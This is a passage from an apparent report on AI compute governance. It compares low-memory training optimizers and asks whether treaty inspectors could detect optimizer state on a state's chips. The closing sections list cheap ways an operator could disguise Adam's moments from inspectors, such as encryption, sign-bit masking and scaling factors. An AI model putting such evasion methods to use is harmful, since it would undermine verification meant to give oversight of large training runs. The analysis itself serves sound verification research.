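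Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, stores the same amount. At each step it adds the new gradient to a running average and orthogonalizes the result before applying it. Any matrix can be broken into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to 1, so no single direction dominates the update.

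A singular value decomposition would do this exactly, but it is slow. Muon approximates it with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. In its simplest form, the program first divides the running average by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It then repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$$

Each round leaves the directions alone and changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$, which moves it closer to 1. Suppose that the running average pushes three times as hard in one direction as in another, so that its singular values are 3 and 1. Dividing by the overall size, $\sqrt{10}$, gives 0.949 and 0.316. Five rounds then have this effect:

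| Round | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.829 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The update is now about equally large in both directions. The program multiplies it by the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights and discards it, keeping only the running average for the next step. Practical versions use a different polynomial that increases small singular values faster.

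Muon requires extra computation. Glentis and colleagues found that, on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the exact decomposition took almost two seconds and the iteration took 14 milliseconds. Muon's developers presented it as an optimizer for hidden layers, and training runs commonly use AdamW for the vocabulary layers.

Lion and Muon keep half as much state as Adam. An inspector would still find an array that has as many entries as the weights and whose values change at every step. But neither optimizer keeps a second moment, so there would be no array whose entries are all zero or positive.

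### Updates from the current gradient alone

The remaining methods try to do without running averages. Glentis and colleagues divide Adam's advantage over SGD into two parts: normalizing the gradient, which needs no memory, and averaging over time, which does. If both of Adam's decay rates are zero, the averages vanish and the rule becomes sign descent:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{G_t}{\sqrt{G_t^2}} = W_t - \eta\,\text{sign}(G_t)$$

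Sign descent acts on each gradient entry separately. It treats an entry of 0.0001 like one of 100, and it can't average out noise between batches. If a weight's true gradient is slightly positive but noise makes it negative in 45% of batches, the weight moves in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one.

Other forms of normalization preserve more of the gradient. SWAN divides each row by its length and then evens out the singular values, much as Muon does, but on the latest gradient instead of a running average. SinkGD, a variant, also combines two normalizations. The normalization is described as stateless, which is accurate for the example matrix because neither method stores anything for it.

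SWAN and SinkGD still keep some state across the whole model, because SWAN's published version runs Adam on the first and last layers and SinkGD's runs AdamW on the embedding layer. When Lee and Kim applied SinkGD to every matrix in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, optimizer memory rounded to 0.0 GB, but the model learned badly. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 98.8, compared with 28.7 for the version with AdamW on the embeddings.

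Lee and Kim attribute this to the large differences in how often words appear. A common token gets a gradient in almost every batch and a rare one hardly ever does, so the embedding layer's gradients are sparse and noisy. Shazeer and Stern found a similar problem in 2018. Adafactor almost completely failed when they kept only column averages of the second moment, but did nearly as well as usual with only row averages. They suspected that the cause was the model's vocabulary matrix, where each row belongs to one token. The rows of common tokens tend to get far larger gradients, and column averages erase that difference.

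SCALE, the optimizer that Glentis and colleagues propose, tries to keep as little state as this problem allows. At each step, the program computes the gradient of every layer. For the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next word, it replaces the gradient with a running average. Then, in every layer, it divides each column by its length and takes a step in that direction:

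$$W_{:,j} \leftarrow W_{:,j} - \eta\,\frac{G_{:,j}}{\lVert G_{:,j}\rVert}$$

Here $G_{:,j}$ is column $j$ of the gradient or, in the output layer, of the running average. If one column of a gradient is (3, 4) and another is (0.3, 0.4), dividing each by its length, 5 or 0.5, turns both into (0.6, 0.8). This removes the difference in size between the columns, but the weight with the larger gradient in each column still moves further, whereas sign descent would move both weights by the same amount.

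Normalizing by columns matters most in the output layer, where each column corresponds to one token and common tokens have much larger gradients. Normalizing that layer by rows produced entries as large as 150, which made training unstable. Column normalization took 0.17 milliseconds on a matrix where Muon's iteration took 14 milliseconds.

Glentis and colleagues gave the output layer momentum because its gradients were the noisiest. They estimated the noise by comparing gradients from ordinary batches with those from much larger ones. Adding momentum to this layer alone required little state and lowered the perplexity of a model with 130 million parameters from 28.9 to 22.6, slightly better than Adam's 23.1.

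Optimizer state can be very small compared with the weights. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, Glentis and colleagues estimate that SCALE needs 13.74 GB for 16-bit weights and state, compared with 13.48 GB for plain SGD. The extra 0.26 GB holds one moment for one layer. APOLLO-Mini needs 14.53 GB, or 1.05 GB more than SGD. Almost all of that is two moments for each of two vocabulary layers (4 × 0.26 = 1.04 GB). In a model with 70 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per token, SCALE would store about a billion numbers as state, compared with 140 billion for Adam.

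SAGE, Lee and Kim's optimizer, reduces the state of the embedding layer and uses SinkGD for the large matrices elsewhere. It applies Lion's rule to the embeddings, storing one moment per weight, and multiplies each step by a factor of at most 1, which shrinks steps in dimensions where gradients have been unusually large. Computing this factor requires only one extra number per dimension, a few thousand in all. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SAGE used 0.9 GB of optimizer memory, while SinkGD with AdamW on the embeddings used 1.9 GB.

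### Less state under the same rule

An operator can also cut memory without leaving Adam. LoRA does so by training fewer weights. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. At rank 16, they together have 589,824 weights for the example matrix. Adam keeps two moments for each weight, or about 1.2 million numbers, which is 0.25% of the usual state. The frozen weights need no moments because they never change.

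However, LoRA limits the total change to the matrix to rank 16. This is often enough to adapt a finished model to a new task, but it works poorly for training a model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which such training needed a period of ordinary training first. ReLoRA, a variant for training from scratch, periodically merges the learned matrices into $W_0$ and starts new ones, so the total change can exceed rank 16. Under LoRA, the optimizer still stores two moments for each trained weight, but a test that compares the size of the state with the size of the model would miss them.

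Fusing the update into the backward pass saves memory for gradients, not optimizer state. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, so the program can update each layer as soon as its gradient is ready, then discard that gradient. Only about one layer's gradient has to be in memory at a time.

Fused updates remove stored gradients but not moments. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Adam needs at least 58 GB to train a model with 7 billion parameters using 16-bit numbers, including 14 GB for gradients and 28 GB for moments. Fused updates save most of the 14 GB but none of the 28 GB. Plain SGD keeps no moments, so with fused updates it stores neither. Fusing also makes it harder to add up gradients over several batches or limit the size of the whole gradient before any weight changes, both of which are common practices. It also removes the separate optimizer update at the end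 of the step, which a verifier may have hoped to detect.

Zhao and colleagues combined GaLore with 8-bit moments and fused updates and showed that a model with 7 billion parameters could be trained on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The optimizer state took less than a tenth of its usual space.

### What is left for an inspector

Plain SGD, sign descent, column normalization without momentum, and SinkGD applied to every layer are stateless, except that they usually need a step counter because most runs change the learning rate on a schedule. Many nearly stateless methods also use Adam for parameters that form vectors instead of matrices, such as the scaling weights between layers. Glentis and colleagues consider the memory for these negligible. A model with 80 layers, two such vectors per layer and 8,192 numbers per vector would have about 2.6 million moments for them,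 compared with 140 billion if Adam were used for the whole model. A rule against any optimizer state would cover these moments, but a rule with a size threshold probably would not.

All the other methods leave a smaller trace. Lion, Muon, Adam-mini and AdamPM store at least one number per weight, so a search for arrays as large as the model's own matrices could still find their state. The same search would miss the state of GaLore, APOLLO and momentum-free Adafactor, except where they keep larger state for the vocabulary layers.

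The table gives the count for the example matrix, using rank 256 for GaLore and APOLLO, rank 16 for LoRA, and groups of eight for AdamPM. The count excludes master weights.

| Method | Numbers stored for the matrix | Anything as large as the matrix? | State in the vocabulary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 469,762,048 | Yes, two arrays | Two moments |
| Adam with fused updates | 469,762,048 | Yes, two arrays | Two moments |
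| 8-bit Adam | 469,762,048, plus 229,376 scale factors | Yes, two arrays at a quarter of the size in bytes | Two moments, 32-bit for embeddings |
| 4-bit Adam | 469,762,048, plus about 1.9 million scale factors | Yes, two arrays at an eighth of the size in bytes | Two moments |
| AdamPM | 264,241,152 | Yes, one array | One moment and a pooled second |
| Adafactor with momentum | 234,917,888 | Yes, one array | One moment and a factored second |
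| Adam-mini | 234,909,696 | Yes, one array | One moment and a shared second |
| SGD with momentum, Lion | 234,881,024 | Yes, one array | One moment |
| Muon | 234,881,024 | Yes, one array | Usually two moments |
| GaLore | 16,777,216 | No | Two moments |
| APOLLO | 14,680,064 | No | Two moments |
| LoRA with Adam | 1,179,648 | No | Usually none, if frozen |
| APOLLO-Mini | about 57,000 | No | Two moments |
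| Adafactor without momentum | 36,864 | No | Row and column sums |
| SWAN, SinkGD | 0 | No | Two moments |
| SAGE | 0 | No | One moment for embeddings |
| SCALE | 0 | No | One moment for the output layer |
| Plain SGD, sign descent | 0 | No | None |

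## Can models be trained at scale without Adam's state?

An operator who gives up only Adam's second moment seems to lose nothing. Developers have trained some of the largest recent models with Muon, which keeps one number for most weights instead of two. The evidence that an operator can give up nearly all the state is weaker. In comparisons on models of about a billion parameters, the best such method came within a few per cent of a good version of Adam. Plain SGD, which stores no optimizer state, has matched Adam only with very small batches or in reinforcement learning.

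Most of these comparisons report perplexity, for which lower is better, and closing a small gap in perplexity can take much more computation. Glentis and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model with a stabilized version of Adam. Doubling the training text from 7.8 to 15.6 billion tokens cut perplexity from 16.80 to 15.85, and doubling it again cut it to 15.11. Each doubling lowered perplexity by about 5%, so an optimizer whose final perplexity is 5% higher than Adam's may need about twice as much computation to catch up. This estimate comes from one small model and one dataset, so it is only a rough guide for others.

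### Why plain SGD fell behind

Until about 2018, researchers generally got better accuracy on new data from SGD with momentum, and used Adam for quick comparisons. Transformers, the architecture of modern language models, reversed this. Glentis and colleagues tried plain SGD on a 130-million-parameter model, with about 131,000 tokens per batch. The loss fell too slowly at low learning rates, and training diverged at high ones.

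Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, review explanations for Adam's advantage over SGD. One is that language contains many rare words. If a common word's weights receive an average gradient of 1 and a rare word's receive 0.001, SGD moves the rare word's weights a thousand times less, but Adam's second moment removes much of the difference. In earlier experiments the paper cites, SGD reduced the loss on rare words much more slowly than Adam did. Adam also had an advantage on other data with many rare categories, but not when all categories were equally common.

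Another explanation is that curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves, differs between layers. For a single weight with curvature $h$, each SGD step multiplies the distance to the best value by $1 - \eta h$, so training diverges if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$. A weight with curvature 5,000 needs a learning rate below 0.0004. Even at 0.0004, a weight with curvature 1 covers 0.04% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 1,700 steps to get halfway. SGD uses one learning rate for both weights, but Adam adjusts the step for each.

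Srećković and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with curvatures from 1 to 5,000. In one version, every block of weights contained both high and low curvatures. In the other, as in a transformer, curvatures were similar within each block but very different between blocks. Adam's lead was larger in the second version.

Neither explanation is complete, because word frequencies and layer structure do not depend on the batch size, but Adam's lead does. Srećković and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers:

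| Tokens per batch | Adam's perplexity | Perplexity of SGD with momentum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 7% |
| 131,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 17% |
| 524,000 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 125% |

Rare words made up a similar share of the large and small batches. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on words of every frequency, and worst on the rare ones. With small batches, SGD did not do especially badly on rare words.

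Their own explanation concerns how each optimizer uses a larger batch. They analyse sign descent because it behaves much like Adam and is simpler. Let $g$ be the true gradient for a weight, $\sigma$ the noise in the gradient from a single example, and $B$ the number of examples in a batch. The average changes in the weight per step are then

$$\text{SGD: } -\eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{sign descent: } -\eta\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\;\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

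The function erf has the same sign as its input and levels off at 1 or −1. Only the second formula contains $B$. Suppose noise gives a weight's gradient the wrong sign in 45% of batches. Sign descent then moves the weight in the right direction 55% of the time, for an average gain of 10% of the learning rate per step. A batch four times as large halves the noise, which reduces the wrong signs to about 40% and doubles the average gain to 20%. SGD's average step stays the same, although individual steps become less noisy.

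With a fixed amount of text, larger batches mean fewer steps. Adam can make up for this by making more progress per step, up to the point where larger batches stop helping. Early in training, SGD's progress depends on the number of steps, so with larger batches it learns less from the same text. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD could match Adam at larger batch sizes too if it ran for long enough.

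### SGD with very small batches

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens using SGD, Adam, Adafactor and Muon. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. All four did best with the smallest batches, where their results were similar, and the differences between them grew with batch size.

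They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. SGD without momentum, using one sequence per batch, performed about as well as AdamW using 512 sequences per batch. But the comparison favoured SGD, because they tried four learning rates for it and ran AdamW only with the settings published for GPT-3. When they tuned the learning rate for each optimizer on a model with 124 million parameters and 2.5 billion tokens, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW. Adafactor with one sequence per batch matched AdamW while storing only row and column sums.

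Srećković and colleagues tuned the learning rates for both optimizers in their larger runs. SGD finished slightly ahead of Adam on a 410-million-parameter model trained on about 8 billion tokens and a billion-parameter model trained on about 14 billion. These runs used batches of 8 and 16 sequences, and they used momentum, so the optimizer stored one number per weight. Together, the two papers make a good case that SGD can train a billion-parameter language model, but the evidence that it can do so with no state and no loss of quality comes from a comparison with an untuned AdamW.

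Marek and colleagues illustrate why small batches make momentum less useful with the loss $x + 10y^2$, which slopes gently along $x$ and forms a steep valley along $y$. With a learning rate of 0.09, each SGD step multiplies $y$ by $1 - 20 \times 0.09 = -0.8$, so the weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other. Momentum averages these opposite jumps, so they largely cancel. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies $y$ by 0.8, so there are no jumps to cancel. Moving the same distance along $x$ then takes nine times as many steps, but smaller batches allow more steps on the same amount of text.

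Small-batch training is hard to scale because each step has to wait for the one before. The billion-parameter run by Srećković and colleagues took five days on one chip. At that pace, training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 15 years. Adding chips would help only a little, because each step processes just 16 sequences, which leaves little work to share.

Chips also work inefficiently on very small batches, because they spend more time moving weights to and from memory than calculating. Marek and colleagues found that batches of one or two sequences cut their chips' useful output by roughly 30–70%. A run with such batches would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time to reach the same quality from the same number of tokens. They recommend at least several hundred tokens per chip at each step, which can add up to many millions of tokens on a large cluster. SGD performs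 worst with batches that large.

This makes small-batch SGD a poor way to train a frontier model in secret, but it could work well for adapting one. Fine-tuning uses far less text, and memory is often the main constraint. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Adafactor with one sequence per batch gave the best balance of accuracy and memory use among the methods they tried. This method trained all the weights and needed about as much memory as LoRA.

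### Nearly stateless training with ordinary batches

SCALE, which keeps one moment for the output layer and almost no other optimizer state, does not need tiny batches. Glentis and colleagues tested it on Llama models with batches of about 131,000 tokens. They searched systematically for good learning rates for models of up to 350 million parameters and adjusted them by hand for the billion-parameter model. They compared SCALE with plain Adam and with Stable-SPAM, a version of Adam that limits sudden spikes in the gradient and periodically resets the momentum. The last column of the table shows results for column normalization alone, which keeps no moments for the weight matrices.

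| Parameters | Tokens | Plain Adam | Stabilized Adam | SCALE | Column normalization alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.4 billion | 30.05 | 28.77 | 30.81 | 39.89 |
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 23.13 | 22.20 | 22.57 | 28.85 |
| 350 million | 7.8 billion | 18.77 | 16.80 | 16.32 | 20.38 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 15.79 | 13.30 | 13.49 | Not reported |

Comparing SCALE only with plain Adam overstates how well SCALE performs. At a billion parameters, SCALE's perplexity was 15% lower than plain Adam's but 1.4% higher than stabilized Adam's. By the rough conversion above, a 1.4% difference corresponds to about 20% more training. Across the four model sizes, SCALE used 35% to 45% as much memory as Adam for weights and optimizer state, and processed text almost as fast.

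Most of the loss in quality comes from removing the last small piece of state. Without the output layer's moment, perplexity was 39% higher than stabilized Adam's for the smallest model and 21% higher at 350 million parameters. The gap shrinks as models grow, but 21% would still correspond to about ten times as much training, if the relation between perplexity and training held over such a large difference. Restoring that moment closed the gap completely at 350 million parameters. An operator can therefore remove most of Adam's state with little loss in quality, but removing all of it would make the model much worse.

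SCALE also performed about as well as stabilized Adam in other tests. When trained on four times as much text, the 350-million-parameter model still did slightly better with SCALE than with stabilized Adam (14.77 against 15.11, where lower is better). SCALE was also slightly better on a Qwen model with 500 million parameters (15.57 against 15.91), while stabilized Adam was slightly better on a GPT-2 model with 355 million (18.90 against 19.00).

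The larger runs are harder to interpret. When 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 19.7 billion tokens, SCALE reached 12.59 and Muon 12.72. Glentis and colleagues had the budget for only one run of each and did not run Adam. They later trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SCALE on 100 billion tokens and reached 9.32, without any sudden jumps in the loss. That run indicates that SCALE is stable on a larger model, but no other optimizer was run for comparison, so it does not show what an operator would lose by using it.

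SAGE has even better published results. When Lee and Kim trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on text from a 6.6-billion-token dataset, SAGE reached a perplexity of 24.33, compared with 27.81 for AdamW, with less than a tenth of the optimizer memory. But they searched for a good learning rate for SAGE, while for the established optimizers they briefly checked higher rates and mostly used published ones.

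Some of the other figures also suggest that the baselines were weak. APOLLO scored 39.54, much worse than AdamW, whereas in Glentis and colleagues' tests it beat plain Adam. By the exchange rate above, AdamW would need about five times as much training to match SAGE. The figures show that SAGE can train a model of this size with little state, but its advantage over a well-tuned Adam is probably much smaller, if it exists at all.

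### How well did researchers tune Adam?

Researchers have more incentive to tune a new optimizer carefully than to tune the Adam baseline they compare it with. Ji and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate separately for each model size before comparing Adam with their own optimizer, AdamPM. Their Adam did substantially better than the Adam baselines in several earlier papers on low-memory methods.

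The plain Adam results from Glentis and colleagues also look weak beside those from Ji and colleagues. Both groups trained Llama models on the same collection of web text. Ji and colleagues reached a perplexity of 14.83 with Adam on a 1.3-billion-parameter model after 13.1 billion tokens. Glentis and colleagues reached a worse perplexity of 15.79 with plain Adam on a model of nearly the same size, despite using 20 billion tokens. Differences in the setups may explain part of this gap, but the stabilized version of Adam is the better baseline for judging what an operator would lose by using SCALE.

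Ji and colleagues found that the second moment could be made much smaller, even when compared with the better-tuned Adam. On the largest model, AdamPM scored 14.73 with one second moment for every eight weights and 15.54 with one for each row, while Adam-mini scored 15.72. All three configurations still keep the complete first moment. APOLLO, which stores about three-quarters of a number per weight in a model of this size, scored 14.20, but Ji and colleagues copied that figure from its developers' paper instead of running the method themselves.

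*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) is an independent comparison of ten optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models were trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla optimum of roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that their optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. After careful tuning, the fastest optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

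Ma also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training as the learning rate fell, so a comparison that stops early can misidentify the better one. Ranganath similarly warns in his survey that reported gains may shrink with fairer tuning or larger models.

These results weaken the claim that new optimizers are much better than AdamW, but an operator who wants to avoid Adam's state only needs an alternative that is about as good. Ma's comparison supports the view that Muon is, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters. Marek and colleagues summarize an earlier comparison in which Lion, Adafactor with momentum, and sign descent with momentum all did about as well as Adam, and only SGD with momentum did worse. All of these optimizers keep at least one extra number per weight, so neither comparison settles how well nearly stateless methods work.

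The time per step matters too. In Glentis and colleagues' test on four chips, a billion-parameter model trained with Muon processed 16% fewer tokens per second than with Adam. That would more than cancel a 1.1-fold gain in learning speed. Larger batches would reduce the slowdown, because Muon's extra computation happens once per step, however much text the step covers.

### Reinforcement learning with plain SGD

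Reinforcement learning is now an important stage of training after a model has learned to predict text. Mukherjee and colleagues studied a form in which the model writes answers to problems whose solutions a program can check, and training makes successful answers more likely. They started from three existing models with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, they trained on 35,000 problems for 270 steps with either AdamW or plain SGD. SGD needed a much higher learning rate. The table shows the average score on six tests of mathematics and science, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

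| Model | Answer limit | AdamW | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 |

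Half of these differences are too small to mean much. Two of the six tests are exams with 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by almost 0.6 points. Still, SGD never fell far behind. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on programming problems with SGD, by an average of 8.7 percentage points when it had one attempt per problem and the shorter answer limit.

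Replacing AdamW with SGD saved 15.7 GB of memory on the 1.7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy. An operator who already has a capable model could therefore improve its reasoning substantially without storing any moments. The experiments did not cover frontier-sized models or much longer runs with large batches.

Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning may need the moments less. The first is that the second moments vary less between weights. The standard deviation of their square roots was 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers. If all the second moments were equal, Adam would scale every weight's step by the same factor, and an operator could get the same effect with SGD by changing the learning rate. But the 22-fold difference leaves some doubt, because gradients were also smaller overall in reinforcement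 learning. Halving every gradient would halve the standard deviation without changing how much the second moments vary relative to their average.

The second reason is that old gradients are a poor guide to new ones, because the model generates its own training examples and these change as it learns. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely each new gradient aligned with the first moment, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Random noise could also produce a value near zero, but then averaging gradients through momentum would help. Adding momentum to SGD instead lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 55.8 to 47.1 with the shorter limit and from 70.0 to 67.3 with the longer one, which supports their explanation for that model. The smaller Qwen model did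 slightly better with momentum.

SGD also changed far fewer weights than AdamW, altering less than 0.5% of them across the experiments, compared with roughly 8–13% for AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute part of this difference to Adam's separate step size for each weight, which enlarges the updates for weights with small gradients.

### What developers have used in large runs

Google used Adafactor instead of Adam to train T5, a 2019 family of models with up to 11 billion parameters. In its original form, Adafactor stores far less than one number per weight. T5 suggests that training with little optimizer state can work at well over a billion parameters, but it does not show how much better Adam would have done with the same computation.

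Google trained PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, using Adafactor without the row and column sums, so the optimizer stored a complete second moment. Marek and colleagues note that PaLM's developers lengthened the second moment's memory during training because this helped the model learn rare words. PaLM is therefore not an example of training with little state, even though T5 was also trained with an optimizer called Adafactor.

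More recently, developers have dropped the second moment for most of the network. Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3 were also trained with Muon. Most such runs still use AdamW for the vocabulary and normalization layers, but these layers hold only a small share of the weights in a very large model.

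These runs show that frontier models can be trained with an optimizer that stores only one number for most weights. That state is still large. For a trillion-parameter model, one 32-bit number per weight takes 4 TB, compared with 8 TB for both of Adam's moments.

The case for training with almost no optimizer state rests on smaller models. SCALE has performed nearly as well as a good version of Adam on models of up to a billion parameters, but the larger runs with SCALE and Adafactor lack a matching Adam run. The evidence is limited partly by what academic researchers can afford. Glentis and colleagues say that computing costs prevented them from testing larger models, and their 100-billion-token run used only 16 chips. A government could afford to repeat that run with a well-tuned Adam and measure any loss in performance from switching before it committed a large cluster.

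### What a compute penalty would mean for a state

Suppose a country needs 10,000 chips for 100 days to train a model with Adam. If an optimizer with less state needs more computation for the same result, the country can run the chips for longer, use more of them, or accept a weaker model. The last column of the table shows how long the country would have to wait before it could train an equally good model in 100 days with this optimizer, assuming its available computing power triples every year.

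| Extra computation | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed for 100 days | Adam run that the original budget would match | Wait for enough computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 days | 11,000 | 91% of the original size | 1 month |
| 50% | 150 days | 15,000 | 67% | 4 months |
| 100% | 200 days | 20,000 | 50% | 8 months |

A 10% penalty would hardly deter anyone, since it is half of the 20% increase that Scher and Thiergart consider manageable for a well-resourced state. A 50% penalty exceeds their figure, but a government that expected a major military or economic advantage might accept a run that took 50 days longer. A 100% penalty would be a serious burden for a state with few chips, which would have to double its secret cluster or run it for twice as long. Either would give inspectors more opportunity to find the cluster. If the state accepted a weaker model instead, the exchange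 rate above suggests that perplexity would be about 5% higher.

Muon probably needs less extra computation than the figure in the first row, and Ma's results suggest that it may even save computation. The estimate for SCALE at a billion parameters is about 20%, right at Scher and Thiergart's limit, but it compares single runs and could easily be wrong by that much in either direction. Plain SGD with one or two sequences per batch would take 40–230% more chip time, even if it learned as much from each token, and would also be far too slow for a frontier model. For reinforcement learning, the measured penalty for SGD is close to zero.

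These percentages also leave out the extra compute needed to get an unfamiliar optimizer working. The state would need trial runs to find good settings, and settings that work on a small model may fail on a large one. A one-in-four chance of having to repeat the whole run once would raise the expected compute by 25%, more than the estimated penalty for SCALE. The state could reduce this risk by saving checkpoints and switching to another optimizer when training became unstable.

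Training without Adam's state would use less memory, which would offset some of the disadvantage. A country that could obtain only older chips might have to split a large model across more of them to fit Adam's state in memory, and communication between chips slows training.

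## Could an inspector find optimizer state in memory or storage?

An inspector who could read all of a machine's memory would probably recognise Adam's moments if the operator had not disguised them. But disguising them is easy, and hardware that rival states would both trust to read the memory is still being researched. A verifier could instead fill the memory with its own data, leaving no room for optimizer state, so no one would need to recognise it. Checkpoints are easier to search than live memory, but the operator can delete them once a run ends.

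### Who reads the memory?

A verifier cannot rely on a search program run on the operator's machine, because the operator could alter what the program reports. The verifier also cannot take away a copy of the memory, because it would contain the model's weights, which the operator most wants to protect, and perhaps customers' data. The search therefore has to happen on site, use something both sides trust, and reveal little more than whether optimizer state is present.

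Attestation is one way to do this with existing chips. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip, and sends it to the verifier, who compares it with a list of approved programs. An approved program could then search the memory and report only whether it found optimizer state. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who broke protections of this kind at low cost, and notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. This weakness is serious under a treaty because the operator owns the chips and can open them.

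Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart write that this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload. In 2024 they rated the feasibility of this use as medium and estimated it would take two to five years, although they thought one design that fits existing chips might be ready for testing in less than two years.

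Progress since then has been limited. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes methods for checking a chip's use locally in its list of remaining research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, rates FlexHEG-based claims about training as "requires R&D".

Even a trusted reader has to look in the right place at the right time. Shavit's scheme takes snapshots at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The operator could hide the optimizer's moments in the same way. Frequent snapshots slow the work, since all the chips in a synchronized run may have to wait while the firmware reads one of them.

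Finding where to look is harder, because different training programs store their data in different parts of memory. Shavit suggested that the operator could certify where its code keeps the weights, and that a server trusted by the verifier could check and sign the code before it runs. This could work for the optimizer's moments in a declared training run, but an operator with a secret run would not disclose where they are stored. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the closely related problem of verifying a workload's code and the location of its model and data when the operator may have obfuscated them. Their summary of open problems does not mention optimizer state, but searching for it would raise the same difficulty.

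### Recognising the moments

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an inspector can identify Adam's moment estimates in a memory snapshot. The argument that an inspector could do so is based on reasoning from Adam's update rule.

Memory is a sequence of bytes, with nothing to mark where a matrix begins or what the matrix is for. The inspector could start by looking for two blocks of equal size, each twice as large as a block of 16-bit weights. Sharding may split these blocks, and lower precision would make them smaller.

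The second moment also has a distinctive sign pattern because its values are never negative. In the standard 32-bit format, the first bit of a number is 1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise, so the first bit of every second-moment value is 0. The chance that a thousand random bits are all 0 is about one in $10^{301}$, so a small sample would rule out coincidence. However, other data without negative values, such as the numbers that stand for tokens, would show the same pattern.

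Change over time is a better clue, and it follows from the update rule. The squared gradient cannot be negative, so over $k$ steps

$$v_{t+k} \ge \beta_2^k\, v_t$$

If $\beta_2$ is 0.95, no second moment can fall by more than about 40% in ten steps, though it can rise by any amount. An inspector with two snapshots could check this limit on decreases for millions of numbers at once.

Rare tokens provide an even clearer pattern in models that keep separate vocabulary layers for input and output. If a token is absent from ten consecutive batches, its row in the input layer receives no gradient. Each first moment in that row shrinks to $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its old value, and each second moment to 60%. A row of several thousand numbers that all shrink by the same factor would be hard to explain as anything but a running average. An inspector who had the weights and moments from consecutive steps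 could also check whether Adam's formula reproduces the change in the weights.

An operator who expected this search could hide every one of these features:

| Feature | Other data that may share it | A cheap disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that match the weights in size | A running average of the weights, or a second model | Cut the blocks into unequal pieces and mix them with other data |
| No negative values | Token numbers, attention scores | Put a random bit in the sign position and clear it before each update |
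| Slow decay at a fixed rate | Other running averages | Multiply each entry by a secret factor that changes at every step |
| Labels in saved files | None | Rename them |

Reordering the numbers would hide the rows but leave the signs and the limit on decay intact. Encryption would hide everything except the amount of data. The chip would have to decrypt and re-encrypt the moments at each update, but this would hardly slow the run. Training an ordinary model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or six million per weight for a batch of a million tokens. Decrypting and re-encrypting the two moments for each weight would add a few dozen more.

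A verifier could rule out such tricks by allowing only approved software. But inspectors who can examine the software would seldom need to look for moments, because they could see the backward pass and the optimizer update in the code.

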